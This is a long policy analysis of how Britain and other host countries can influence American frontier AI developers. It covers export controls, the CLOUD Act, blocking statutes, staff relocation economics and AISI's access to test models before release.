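A win for the customer would not necessarily help researchers. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving an employee direct access to model weights probably releases technology to her. US export law therefore reaches the people who build a model more easily than those who pay to use it.

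### Foreign staff and foreign offices

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic cut off its foreign employees along with everyone else. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, relaying the New York Times, reports that managers changed their explanation several times and that many staff still did not understand the order nearly a week later.

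The letter of 26 June exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Because the letter did not mention Fable 5, for the next four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could apparently use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

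No published account appears to describe what happened inside the London, Zurich or Tokyo offices. The order's wording clearly covered them. Even an American citizen working in London probably needed a licence, because the requirement applied to any destination as well as to any foreign person. It is less clear whether the exemption of 26 June covered people formally employed by a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the offices presumably did not stop work altogether.

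If Anthropic had obeyed the order by keeping the models on for Americans in London and cutting off their British colleagues, it could have broken British law. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so the British staff might have claimed discrimination. An instruction from a foreign government is not normally a defence.

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that US officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models generally, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that a permanent rule of this kind might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them.

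### A British researcher in London and San Francisco

The June order was an extreme use of much older rules on deemed exports, under which sharing controlled technology or source code within a country counts as exporting it. The American rules cover every foreign person in the country, unlike Japan's.

An American developer exports source code to the UK when an employee in San Francisco sends it to a British colleague in London. If the code is on the US control list, the company has to check whether that kind of code needs a licence for Britain, though there is often an exception for close allies.

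She then opens the file on her screen and explains it to a Chinese colleague at the next desk. Under US rules this can be a "deemed re-export" to China, although both of them are in London. British export law would not normally apply to the conversation.

A year later she moves to San Francisco on a work visa. If an American colleague shows her the code there, he makes a deemed export to the UK, because her most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the destination. The deemed export rule stops applying to her when she becomes a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

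| Release of listed source code | Ordinary US rule | If the June order covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent from San Francisco to the British researcher in London | Export to the UK; often no licence needed | Licence needed |
| Shown by her to a Chinese colleague in London | Deemed re-export to China; licence likely | Licence needed |
| Shown to her in San Francisco on a work visa | Deemed export to the UK; often no licence needed | Licence needed |
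| Shown to her in San Francisco after she gains permanent residence | Not an export | No licence needed |

Where the ordinary rule requires a licence, each application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the employee will pass on the technology. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. The June order removed the usual distinction between British and Chinese employees.

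General-purpose models are not normally on the US export control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Most of what a London researcher handles therefore currently needs no licence, but a single letter can change this in an afternoon, as happened in June.

US controls can also apply to work done abroad. Cremean (2026) discusses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to some foreign-made items because they were produced with American technology or equipment. US export law also covers almost anything located in the United States, wherever it came from. If the London researcher writes controlled code herself and stores the only copy on a server in California, she may need American permission to download it.

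### How secure is access to an American model?

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue from the episode that access to the most capable models is "a privilege granted by the producing state", which can withdraw it in days and without regard to its allies. They compare AI developers to the hubs of the global financial system, which a government can use to cut other countries off. They focus on countries that buy access to models, but the June order suggests that a country whose residents help to build the models has no firmer claim to access.

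This description of what Washington can do is hard to dispute. Businesses in allied countries lost Fable 5 overnight, usually with no right to compensation. But the claim about allies is a little too strong. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI could still test Mythos 5 while the US restricted the model to selected American organisations, although Anthropic withheld the next version from the institute.

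The argument needs to account for the harm the order did to the United States itself. The order took the models away from American companies as well, including those that used them to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale weeks before. More than 80 cyber security executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described US policy as volatile, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, thought the "kill switch" had backfired. The government reversed itself within three weeks, presumably because the restriction did more harm than officials expected, because they had got what they wanted from Anthropic, or both.

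I think cutting off foreigners will cause less disruption next time, because Anthropic shut out Americans only because it had no quick way to check nationality. If developers start verifying users' nationality, the US government could cut off foreigners without affecting domestic customers. The trusted-partner list of 26 June was a step in that direction. Barring foreign researchers would still hurt the developer, which would lose their work as well as their subscriptions, so London's staff have some protection that its customers lack.

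The longer-term risk to the US is that customers and governments will turn to non-US suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* notes that strict American controls on satellites and encryption encouraged other countries to develop their own. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built despite decades of alliance with Washington because it could not be sure the US would never deny it GPS.

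But their own figures suggest that leaving would be much harder in AI. The cost of training a leading model has been multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the US and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. A frontier model also falls behind within months, whereas a navigation system stays useful for decades. The most likely substitute is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In a British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the best of these, Kimi K3, did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. That gap limits how many customers the US would lose at first, though Woodward and Rogoyski think it is narrowing.

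### Ownership and the CLOUD Act

The US government can also act through the parent company, without using export law or enforcing anything in Britain. If it forbids a line of research, the parent has to obey and can cancel the London team's budget and accounts the same day.

US law can also reach data held in London. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal. Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. Under the Act, investigators with the appropriate warrant or order can require communications and cloud computing companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

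The Act mainly concerns customers' data, such as a British user's conversations with a chatbot. It could also reach a developer's model weights if the developer stored them with an American cloud company, because the developer would then be the customer. If a developer keeps the weights on its own machines in London, American investigators would use an ordinary subpoena to the parent company, which generally has to produce documents its subsidiary holds if it can obtain them.

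A demand under the CLOUD Act gives investigators information but no power to run a laboratory, and it is less threatening to a host government than an export order. But storing a model in Britain would not keep it from the US authorities while an American company controls it.

A company can sometimes ask an American judge to cancel a CLOUD Act demand because it conflicts with foreign law. The Act provides a specific procedure for this only if the foreign country has a data agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor a US resident. Britain signed the first such agreement in 2019.

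### Laws that forbid obedience to foreign orders

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, build the capacity to run models domestically and keep downloadable models as a fallback. A host can also pass a blocking statute, which makes it illegal for companies on its territory to obey the foreign order.

Under Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, ministers can forbid anyone doing business in the UK to comply with foreign trade measures that apply outside the foreign country and damage British trading interests. In some circumstances, they can also forbid people in Britain to give documents or commercial information to foreign authorities. Anyone who disobeys can be fined.

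British ministers used the Act against American export controls in 1982. The Reagan administration had tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. They ordered four companies to ignore the ban. One of them, John Brown Engineering, shipped turbines from Clydebank, and the US retaliated by restricting its access to American technology. The US lifted the controls that November, after other European governments had also resisted them.

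John Brown's turbines were in Scotland, where the company could load them onto a ship. Anthropic, by contrast, complied in June 2026 by switching off a service, probably on computers in the United States. A British order could have forbidden its London subsidiary to cooperate, but would not have restored the service. The Act also targets foreign measures that apply to conduct outside the country imposing them, and closing an account in California is conduct inside the United States.

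The 1980 Act would be more useful if a copy of the weights were in a British data centre and the US ordered the subsidiary to delete it. Ministers could forbid the deletion, which would give the British staff a legal reason to refuse the parent company's instruction. The parent might still be able to delete the copy remotely.

Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act works in a similar way but carries heavier penalties, including up to five years in prison. Since 1992 Canada has used it to forbid Canadian companies to comply with the US embargo on Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian stores removed Cuban-made pyjamas from sale, then put them back after the Canadian government began investigating. The host government thus changed what an American-owned subsidiary did. But the pyjamas, like the turbines, were already in the host's territory, and their sale mattered very little to either government.

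Switzerland takes a narrower approach. Article 271 of its criminal code forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without permission. An American investigator who questioned Anthropic's staff in Zurich could break this law, but the law would not stop the US parent company from cutting off their access to a model.

### How American courts treat conflicting orders

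A blocking statute is partly intended to put the company in a difficult position. The company can tell an American judge that complying would be a crime abroad and hope the judge excuses it.

A host state's blocking statute, which restricts giving evidence for foreign lawsuits, will often fail to stop an American court from ordering disclosure. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers argued that such a statute prevented them from giving documents to the other side in an American lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held that the statute did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. Judges instead weigh factors including how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and each country's interests.

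A few years earlier, American courts had fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $25,000 a day, more than $1.8m in total, for failing to produce records from its branch in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted disclosure. US courts sometimes excuse conduct that a foreign government compelled on its own territory, but they want evidence of real compulsion and seldom accept a risk of it.

American courts give more weight to a foreign law if the foreign government enforces it. Britain would therefore strengthen Google's excuse there by showing that it was ready to prosecute the company, but this would be awkward because Britain is also trying to keep Google's laboratory.

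All these cases concerned documents. An export order leaves a company even less freedom to follow the host state's law, because someone who wilfully breaks US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison, while the penalty under the British Act is a fine. Executives who live in San Francisco will nearly always obey the American order.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted customer data available to the authorities. It used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets ministers require a company to maintain the technical ability to help with surveillance and forbids the company from disclosing the order. The data was stored in Apple's iCloud under Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts files so that Apple cannot read them. According to press reports, the order covered users worldwide.

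Apple did not build the access. In February it withdrew the setting from new users in Britain and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court for surveillance complaints. In April the tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret.

American officials criticized the demand in unusually blunt terms. Donald Trump compared it to something China would do. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, said access to Americans' data would egregiously violate their privacy, and ordered a review of whether Britain had breached the two countries' data agreement. British investigators depended on that agreement much more than American ones did. In the agreement's first two years, Britain used it to make more than 20,000 requests to American companies, while the US made 63 to British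 companies.

In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The British government did not confirm the details. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Apple still could not offer the setting in Britain.

Britain gave up its claim to change Apple's product for Americans but kept its claim over people in Britain. The US got protection for its own citizens and, as far as is publicly known, did not insist on the same for British citizens. Apple kept its encryption intact elsewhere by offering British customers a less secure service. A government with an ordinary interest in good relations with Washington probably can't expect to get much further than this in regulating an American product.

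An AI model is harder to vary by country than a storage setting. British ministers could order a developer to put extra safeguards on UK accounts, much as Apple removed an iCloud feature from them. But if they ordered DeepMind's London staff to train Gemini differently, Americans would use the altered weights too, and the US government would have the same objection it made over iCloud.

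## What the sites contribute and whether the work could move

A British minister who wants to use a London laboratory as leverage in a dispute with its American parent needs to know how much the parent depends on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that their foreign offices contribute to frontier models, but none publishes a breakdown of which office did what. Outsiders have to infer each office's role from press statements, job advertisements, company accounts and the names of team leaders.

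### London's part in Gemini

In the message to staff that Pichai and Hassabis published in August 2026, Hassabis called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google", meaning the whole laboratory, including its Californian teams. Google publishes Gemini's technical papers under a collective name and doesn't say which office each contributor works in, so it is hard to tell from the author lists how much each site contributed.

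People from DeepMind, which was founded in Britain, had a large part in directing Gemini from the start. *Google DeepMind Gemini*, an online compilation of reports about the model, quotes an August 2023 article that named three people in charge: Jeff Dean of Google, and Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, both longtime DeepMind executives. The three oversaw hundreds of employees.

That evidence is now out of date. Noam Shazeer, another co-lead, left for OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that Dean and Vinyals left on the day Google announced Kavukcuoglu's new job. Kavukcuoglu works in California. In Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers described a gradual shift of power to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied this and said much of the laboratory's leadership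 would stay in London.

Both could be right, because Google can move control of a project without moving many people. One of the engineers told Nolan that when something underperforms, Google usually responds with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". British law still covers the members of a London team that loses its computing budget to a Californian one, but the team contributes less to the next model.

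### OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI signed a partnership with the British government in 2025, it said its London researchers and engineers were contributing to its frontier models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, later credited the London team with work on Codex and GPT-5.2. Neither statement identifies a part of a model that the London team built.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Training* is for a London post on the team that produces the company's large language models, with work on architecture, optimisation and "flagship models". It shows that OpenAI wants to do some of its most central research in London, but not how much it already does there.

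The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary show that its research and development costs rose from £48.2m in 2024 to £117.8m in 2025, according to Világgazdaság. The 2025 figure was under half a per cent of the whole group's spending, but this comparison understates London's share of the research because much of the group's money goes on computing power. Pay may be a better guide to London's contribution. The subsidiary's staff received £87.4m in wages and £167.8m in shares, an average of £2.3m each. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) notes that the largest packages go to researchers on the most advanced models, while London also houses sales, marketing and government affairs teams. OpenAI is unlikely to pay this much for work it considers marginal, even while competing with Meta for staff.

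Anthropic's London office has about 60 safety researchers, according to a LinkedIn post by Pip White, the company's regional head, reported in Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). There seems to be no independent count. Safety researchers study, for example, whether a model deceives its users or helps attackers. Losing them could delay a release or make it riskier, but it would not stop Anthropic from training the model. Anthropic calls its Zurich office "research-focused", and the post-training work there may be closer to production than London's safety research.

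### Where the computers and the weights are

In *London calling* (March 2026), the law firm CMS suggested that the development of frontier models in the UK might shift questions of compliance towards English law, and referred to models "developed, trained, and fine-tuned in the UK". Researchers in London certainly help to develop frontier models, but there is little sign that anyone trains the largest ones on machines in the UK.

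OpenAI's main Stargate data centre is in Texas, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*. Anthropic's largest known cluster of Amazon chips is also in the United States. Google trained the first Gemini models on its own chips in several data centres, which it did not identify. No developer appears to have announced a frontier training run in Britain, Canada, Switzerland or Japan.

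Stargate UK might not have changed this. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes the project's purpose as "sovereign compute", which would let British organisations process sensitive data inside the country. That means running finished models, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy of the weights in the UK to do so, and ministers could have passed a law that applied to that copy. Cloud companies already offer some British customers AI processing that stays in the UK, so copies of some released models are probably there now.

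The developers have not disclosed where they keep the weights of unreleased models or which London staff can copy them. It is also unknown whether a London team can start a large training run without approval from California. If it needs approval, the British government has authority over people who can propose such a run but can't start it on their own.

### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a government threatens to close a developer's office unless the developer meets a demand. The developer will comply if it believes the threat and if complying would harm it less than moving or replacing the staff. The threat is credible only if closing the office would harm the government less than dropping the demand.

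In this example, whose figures are invented, a developer has 300 staff in London. Closing the office would cost the developer £300m, mainly by delaying its next model, and Britain £200m in lost tax, local spending and American goodwill.

The government asks for a report on every serious safety incident. The reports would cost the company £5m and are worth £20m to Britain. The company would much rather write them than lose its office, but it can see that ministers would not give up £200m to get them. A fine works better, because ministers can credibly threaten a £10m penalty that costs the government £1m to impose, and the company saves money by complying.

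Now suppose the government demands a six-month halt to training. The halt is worth £1bn to the government because of the danger it expects to avoid, but it would cost the company £5bn. Ministers might close the London office if the company refused. The company would let them, because losing the office would cost far less than halting, and it would carry on training in America.

| Invented figures | Incident reports, threat of closure | Incident reports, threat of a fine | Halt to training, threat of closure |
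|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company of complying | £5m | £5m | £5,000m |
| Cost to the company if the government acts | £300m | £10m | £300m |
| Cost to the government of acting | £200m | £1m | £200m |
| Cost to the government of giving up | £20m | £20m | £1,000m |
| Result | Threat not credible | Company complies | Company refuses |

The model overstates the government's position in the last case. Once the company has refused to halt, closing the office won't make it do so. Closure can only show that ministers will keep their word next time, which may not be worth £200m. A law with fixed penalties and an independent regulator helps because ministers don't have to decide during each dispute whether to impose the penalty.

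A developer that is also unsure whether the government would close its office should compare the cost of complying with the £300m it would lose, multiplied by the chance of closure. A one-in-sixty chance is enough to make it provide the incident reports, but even certain closure wouldn't make it accept the halt. A host can therefore get concessions that cost the company little by making threats it probably wouldn't carry out, but no threat to the office will get it a concession that costs the company more than the office is worth.

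The model leaves out the company's British customers, whom it might also lose by defying the government. It also treats leaving as a single decision, though a company can leave gradually by placing new projects elsewhere. If a fifth of the London staff resigned each year and the company hired all their replacements in California, the office would shrink by almost half in three years without anyone relocating.

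### What American companies did when visas ran short

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) provides good evidence on how employers respond when a government restricts whom they can hire in one country. Glennon studied 2,263 American multinationals, linking their records for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, to confidential government data on their staff abroad.

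Glennon's first method used a sudden cut in the annual visa limit for private employers, from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She compared companies that had relied heavily on these visas in 2001 with companies that had not applied for any. The two groups' foreign workforces had been growing at similar rates before the cut. Afterwards, the heavy users increased their foreign staff by 27 per cent more than the others. At their existing foreign offices, all of this extra growth was in research jobs.

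Glennon also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, because heavy users of the visas might have differed from other companies in ways she could not measure. The government had received far more applications than it could grant and chose among them at random, so some companies lost more workers than others by chance. For every visa a company failed to get, it added about 0.4 jobs abroad. Companies with operations in at least 15 countries added about 0.9. Much of the growth was in China, India and Canada.

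An average company that lost ten workers to the lottery therefore hired about four people abroad and did not replace the other six. Research jobs move in response to government rules, but for most companies foreign staff are a poor substitute. Google has offices all over the world, so it is more like the companies that replaced nearly all the workers they lost.

The study covers hiring in all industries up to 2014, and it measures where companies added jobs, not whether they moved existing teams. The work also went from headquarters to foreign offices, whereas a British rule would push it back towards headquarters, which is probably easier. Glennon explains that companies prefer to keep research near headquarters because know-how is hard to pass on at a distance and they want to control it. In 2018, American multinationals did 85 per cent of their research, measured by spending, in the United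 States. A developer unhappy with British rules would therefore be moving work to where it would normally prefer to have it, provided it could get the people into the United States.

### Edmonton and Zurich

DeepMind has already closed a foreign laboratory, its office in Edmonton, Canada. The office opened in 2017 as the company's first research site outside the UK. DeepMind said it chose the city for its links with the University of Alberta, and nearly a dozen of the university's graduates had already joined the company. According to *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023), the office centred on three of the university's researchers, above all Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

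DeepMind shut its Edmonton office in January 2023 to save money. It told Global News that Edmonton was the only foreign site it managed itself and was "far more resource-intensive to operate" than its offices in Google buildings. It kept its Montreal and Toronto offices. In an internal memo described in Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*, DeepMind offered the researchers jobs at other offices, while support staff lost theirs.

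Sutton's fame and the site's close tie to a university did not keep the parent company from closing it. No Canadian rule prompted the closure, so it is weak evidence about how a developer would respond to regulation. It does show that a parent company can lose so little by leaving a small site that routine budget cuts determine whether it stays open. Sutton stayed in Edmonton and joined an American start-up, Keen Technologies, later that year.

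Researchers in Zurich have also changed employers without leaving the city. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind, then set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. All three left for Meta in June 2025. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) reports that Beyer said he would stay in Zurich.

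Swiss law covered Beyer's work under all three American employers. Companies will open offices where researchers this scarce live. A developer that ordered its Zurich staff to California could lose many of them to a nearby competitor, which raises the cost of moving in the bargaining model. But a young office could also lose much of its expertise if three people resigned. A host that had built its policy around OpenAI's Zurich site would have had to start again with Meta.

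The same thing is happening in London on a larger scale. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in 2026, as did his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Nolan describes them as London-based, though it is unclear where they work now. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London* that American developers are taking record amounts of office space there and squeezing local start-ups. The more of these developers there are in London, the easier it is for someone who refuses to relocate to find another job there. Non-competes delay such moves, but not for long.

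Replacing the most senior people can be extremely expensive. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and he stayed for less than two years. Most people in an office of several hundred are much easier to replace, so that figure can't be multiplied across the whole staff. But the case suggests that a developer's cost of losing a site depends heavily on a few people, and that a host government may not know who they are.

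### A data centre paused and an office leased

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, but four days later it announced its first permanent London office, with more than twice the space its staff then needed. Its plans for the office had not changed by the autumn, according to ITPro's *The UK has the talent, ambition, and entrepreneurial energy*.

The difference in costs explains most of this. A data centre uses huge amounts of electricity, which is expensive in Britain, and it can be built almost anywhere. An office uses little, and the people OpenAI wants already live nearby. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies uncertainty over AI and copyright as the regulatory complaint, which also affects a data centre much more than a research office. OpenAI can avoid Britain's copyright rules by training its models abroad and still keep its London staff.

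OpenAI also gave up very little by pausing the project, because the building did not exist yet. OpenAI had apparently not visited one of the main sites before the announcement, according to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026), and an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes a statement that OpenAI would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed it. This sounds like an opening offer, and OpenAI was using it to put pressure on the host state. But Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a share sale, and Semafor reports that it had decided not to expand the Texas site. OpenAI might have paused the British project whatever ministers did about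 copyright.

### The legal cost of closing a site

Under British law, an employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must begin talks with a recognised union or elected staff representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect. For 100 or more, the minimum is 45 days. The employer must also notify the government. The talks must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, and the employer must seek agreement but doesn't have to reach it.

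If the employer skips the consultation, a tribunal can award each worker up to 180 days' pay, up from a maximum of 90 before April 2026. Based roughly on the wages in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, paying all 110 staff for 45 days would cost about £11m, and the maximum award for failing to consult would be about £43m. Statutory redundancy pay adds little, since it is capped at roughly £22,500 a person and only those with two years' service qualify.

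These are small sums for a group that spent $34 billion in the same year. Contractual notice, unfinished leases and compensation for unvested shares could easily cost more. Consultation helps a host government mainly by giving it warning. Ministers would have several weeks to make a counter-offer, and competitors could also use that time to recruit the staff.

Other hosts have broadly similar rules. In Ontario, an employer that dismisses 50 to 199 people within four weeks must normally give eight weeks' notice. Swiss law requires consultation before ten or more dismissals at a workplace with 21 to 99 employees, a rule that might just cover an office like Anthropic's. Swiss employers with at least 250 staff must negotiate a compensation plan if they dismiss 30 or more. In Japan, judges can reverse redundancies if the company had no real need for them or made too little effort to avoid them,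 so a profitable developer might find Tokyo the hardest of these cities to leave quickly.

### Visas, remote work and automated research

American visa policy can make a London or Toronto office more valuable. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B applications for people outside the United States. If a developer can't bring an engineer to San Francisco, it has a reason to employ her in a country that will admit her. Glennon's results suggest that companies did this in Canada after 2004.

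American visa limits do less to keep engineers in a host country once a company employs them there. The L-1, another American visa, has no annual limit and lets companies transfer managers and people with specialised knowledge from their foreign offices, usually after a year's employment. A company can therefore hire an engineer in London and transfer them to California once they qualify. This makes it harder for a host to keep researchers and makes a company's threat to move its existing team more believable.

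London researchers already run experiments on machines thousands of miles away, so their employers have no technical need to keep them in Britain. But if a researcher works remotely from her home in London, her employer still has to follow British employment law. Closing the office therefore changes Britain's authority very little unless she leaves the country or her employer replaces her.

Automation could matter more. Dean and Vinyals left Google and founded Discovery Loop with Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to automate scientific research, beginning with machine learning. The company's website describes a future in which a handful of people do the work of massive teams. The founders have an incentive to be optimistic because they need to raise money, and The Next Web reports that Vinyals himself said current models are not "super strong at" thinking of new ideas to try.

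If most of the routine work disappears, the researchers who choose the ideas could become even harder to replace, and a host where many of them live might gain. If the systems learn to choose the ideas too, the cost of losing a London office will fall. Suppose it fell from £300m to £50m in the invented example. The company would still write incident reports costing £5m if it saw at least a one in ten chance of closure, up from one in sixty. But the government would lose its leverage over demands costing between £50m and £300m, such as a month's delay for outside testing that costs the company £100m.

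## What governments have obtained by request and by compulsion

British ministers have obtained a lot from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by asking, including the chance to test models before release. No British minister is publicly known to have threatened to close a frontier developer's office. Authorities in France, Canada and Australia have been more forceful, each with an American company that had no known frontier research site in the country. The useful facts about each case are what the government wanted, which power it used, what it got, and whether having researchers in the country made any difference.

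### The British agreements

During 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three developers. None is legally binding, so the government could not sue a company for ignoring its memorandum.

Anthropic signed the first of these agreements, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in February. The company agreed to continue its research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI and to explore uses of its models in public services, but it did not promise to hand over any model before release. The most concrete result so far is commercial. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which will start by helping people find work and training.

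OpenAI committed to even less in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), where most of the practical terms follow the words "may include". They cover a possible programme for sharing technical information with AISI and a possible role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants data centres built. OpenAI broke no promise in the memorandum when it paused Stargate UK nine months later.

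Google's promises are firmer. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company provides AISI with "priority technical access" to its frontier models and British scientists with priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome. The agreement lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. It does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public or only before other outside testers. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that adds shared data and joint papers. The first research subjects are AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is not doing what its developers intend.

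Demis Hassabis signed the December memorandum as head of the London laboratory, but the party to it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. This makes practical sense because Google LLC controls the models. It also means that the only developer headquartered in London made its promise to Britain through a company beyond Britain's enforcement powers.

The government's commitments in these agreements are just as loose. It offers cooperation and publicity, and the Google memorandum expressly rules out any advantage in competitions for public contracts. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) criticises agreements of this kind because Britain has little recourse if a partner fails to deliver or acts against its interests. The criticism is fair, but a binding agreement might have contained much less. Google would be unlikely to promise a foreign government priority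 access to every frontier model for three years if a court could award damages for late access.

### What AISI gets to test

AISI's testers check models for dangerous capabilities, try to bypass their safeguards, and report what they find to the developer. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, ministers said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings led to "tangible changes" before release. This is the government's account of its own institute, and the answer does not list the changes.

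The best-known test, in April 2026, was of Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. AISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the whole attack three times. No model had finished it before. It did better with more computing power, so the results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. However, the network was artificial, and the testers told the model what to do and gave it a way in.

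AISI published these results six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government wrote an open letter to businesses about the threat the same week. Britain could hardly have learned this much by applying employment law to Anthropic's London staff or by reading the company's accounts.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

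Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, and that this had helped to identify risks in advance. This access gave Britain information that few other governments had, but it does not give AISI a veto, and the decision to release the models remained Anthropic's.

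### Courting Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models gave British ministers a chance in the spring of 2026 to encourage the company to expand in Britain. According to press reports in early April, officials were preparing proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second share listing there. Later that month, Anthropic announced a new office with room for 800 people, which the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called a vote of confidence in British expertise.

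It is hard to say how much of this was due to ministers. Anthropic had announced in September 2025, months before the quarrel became public, that it would triple its workforce abroad. City AM notes that the new office is in the same part of London as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which suggests the company went where it could hire. The more ambitious request has so far not been met, since Anthropic's share prospectus in October was for a listing on Nasdaq.

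Courting Anthropic does not seem to have given the government any influence over the company's models either. Within five months of announcing the larger office, Anthropic released a frontier model without showing it to AISI.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a limited group of approved partners. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the UK's AISI did not get the model before release, although comparable American organisations did. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. After months of talks, the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 around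 the same time, but it did not get the new version.

The US government was probably involved in decisions to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In August, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) counted this episode as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

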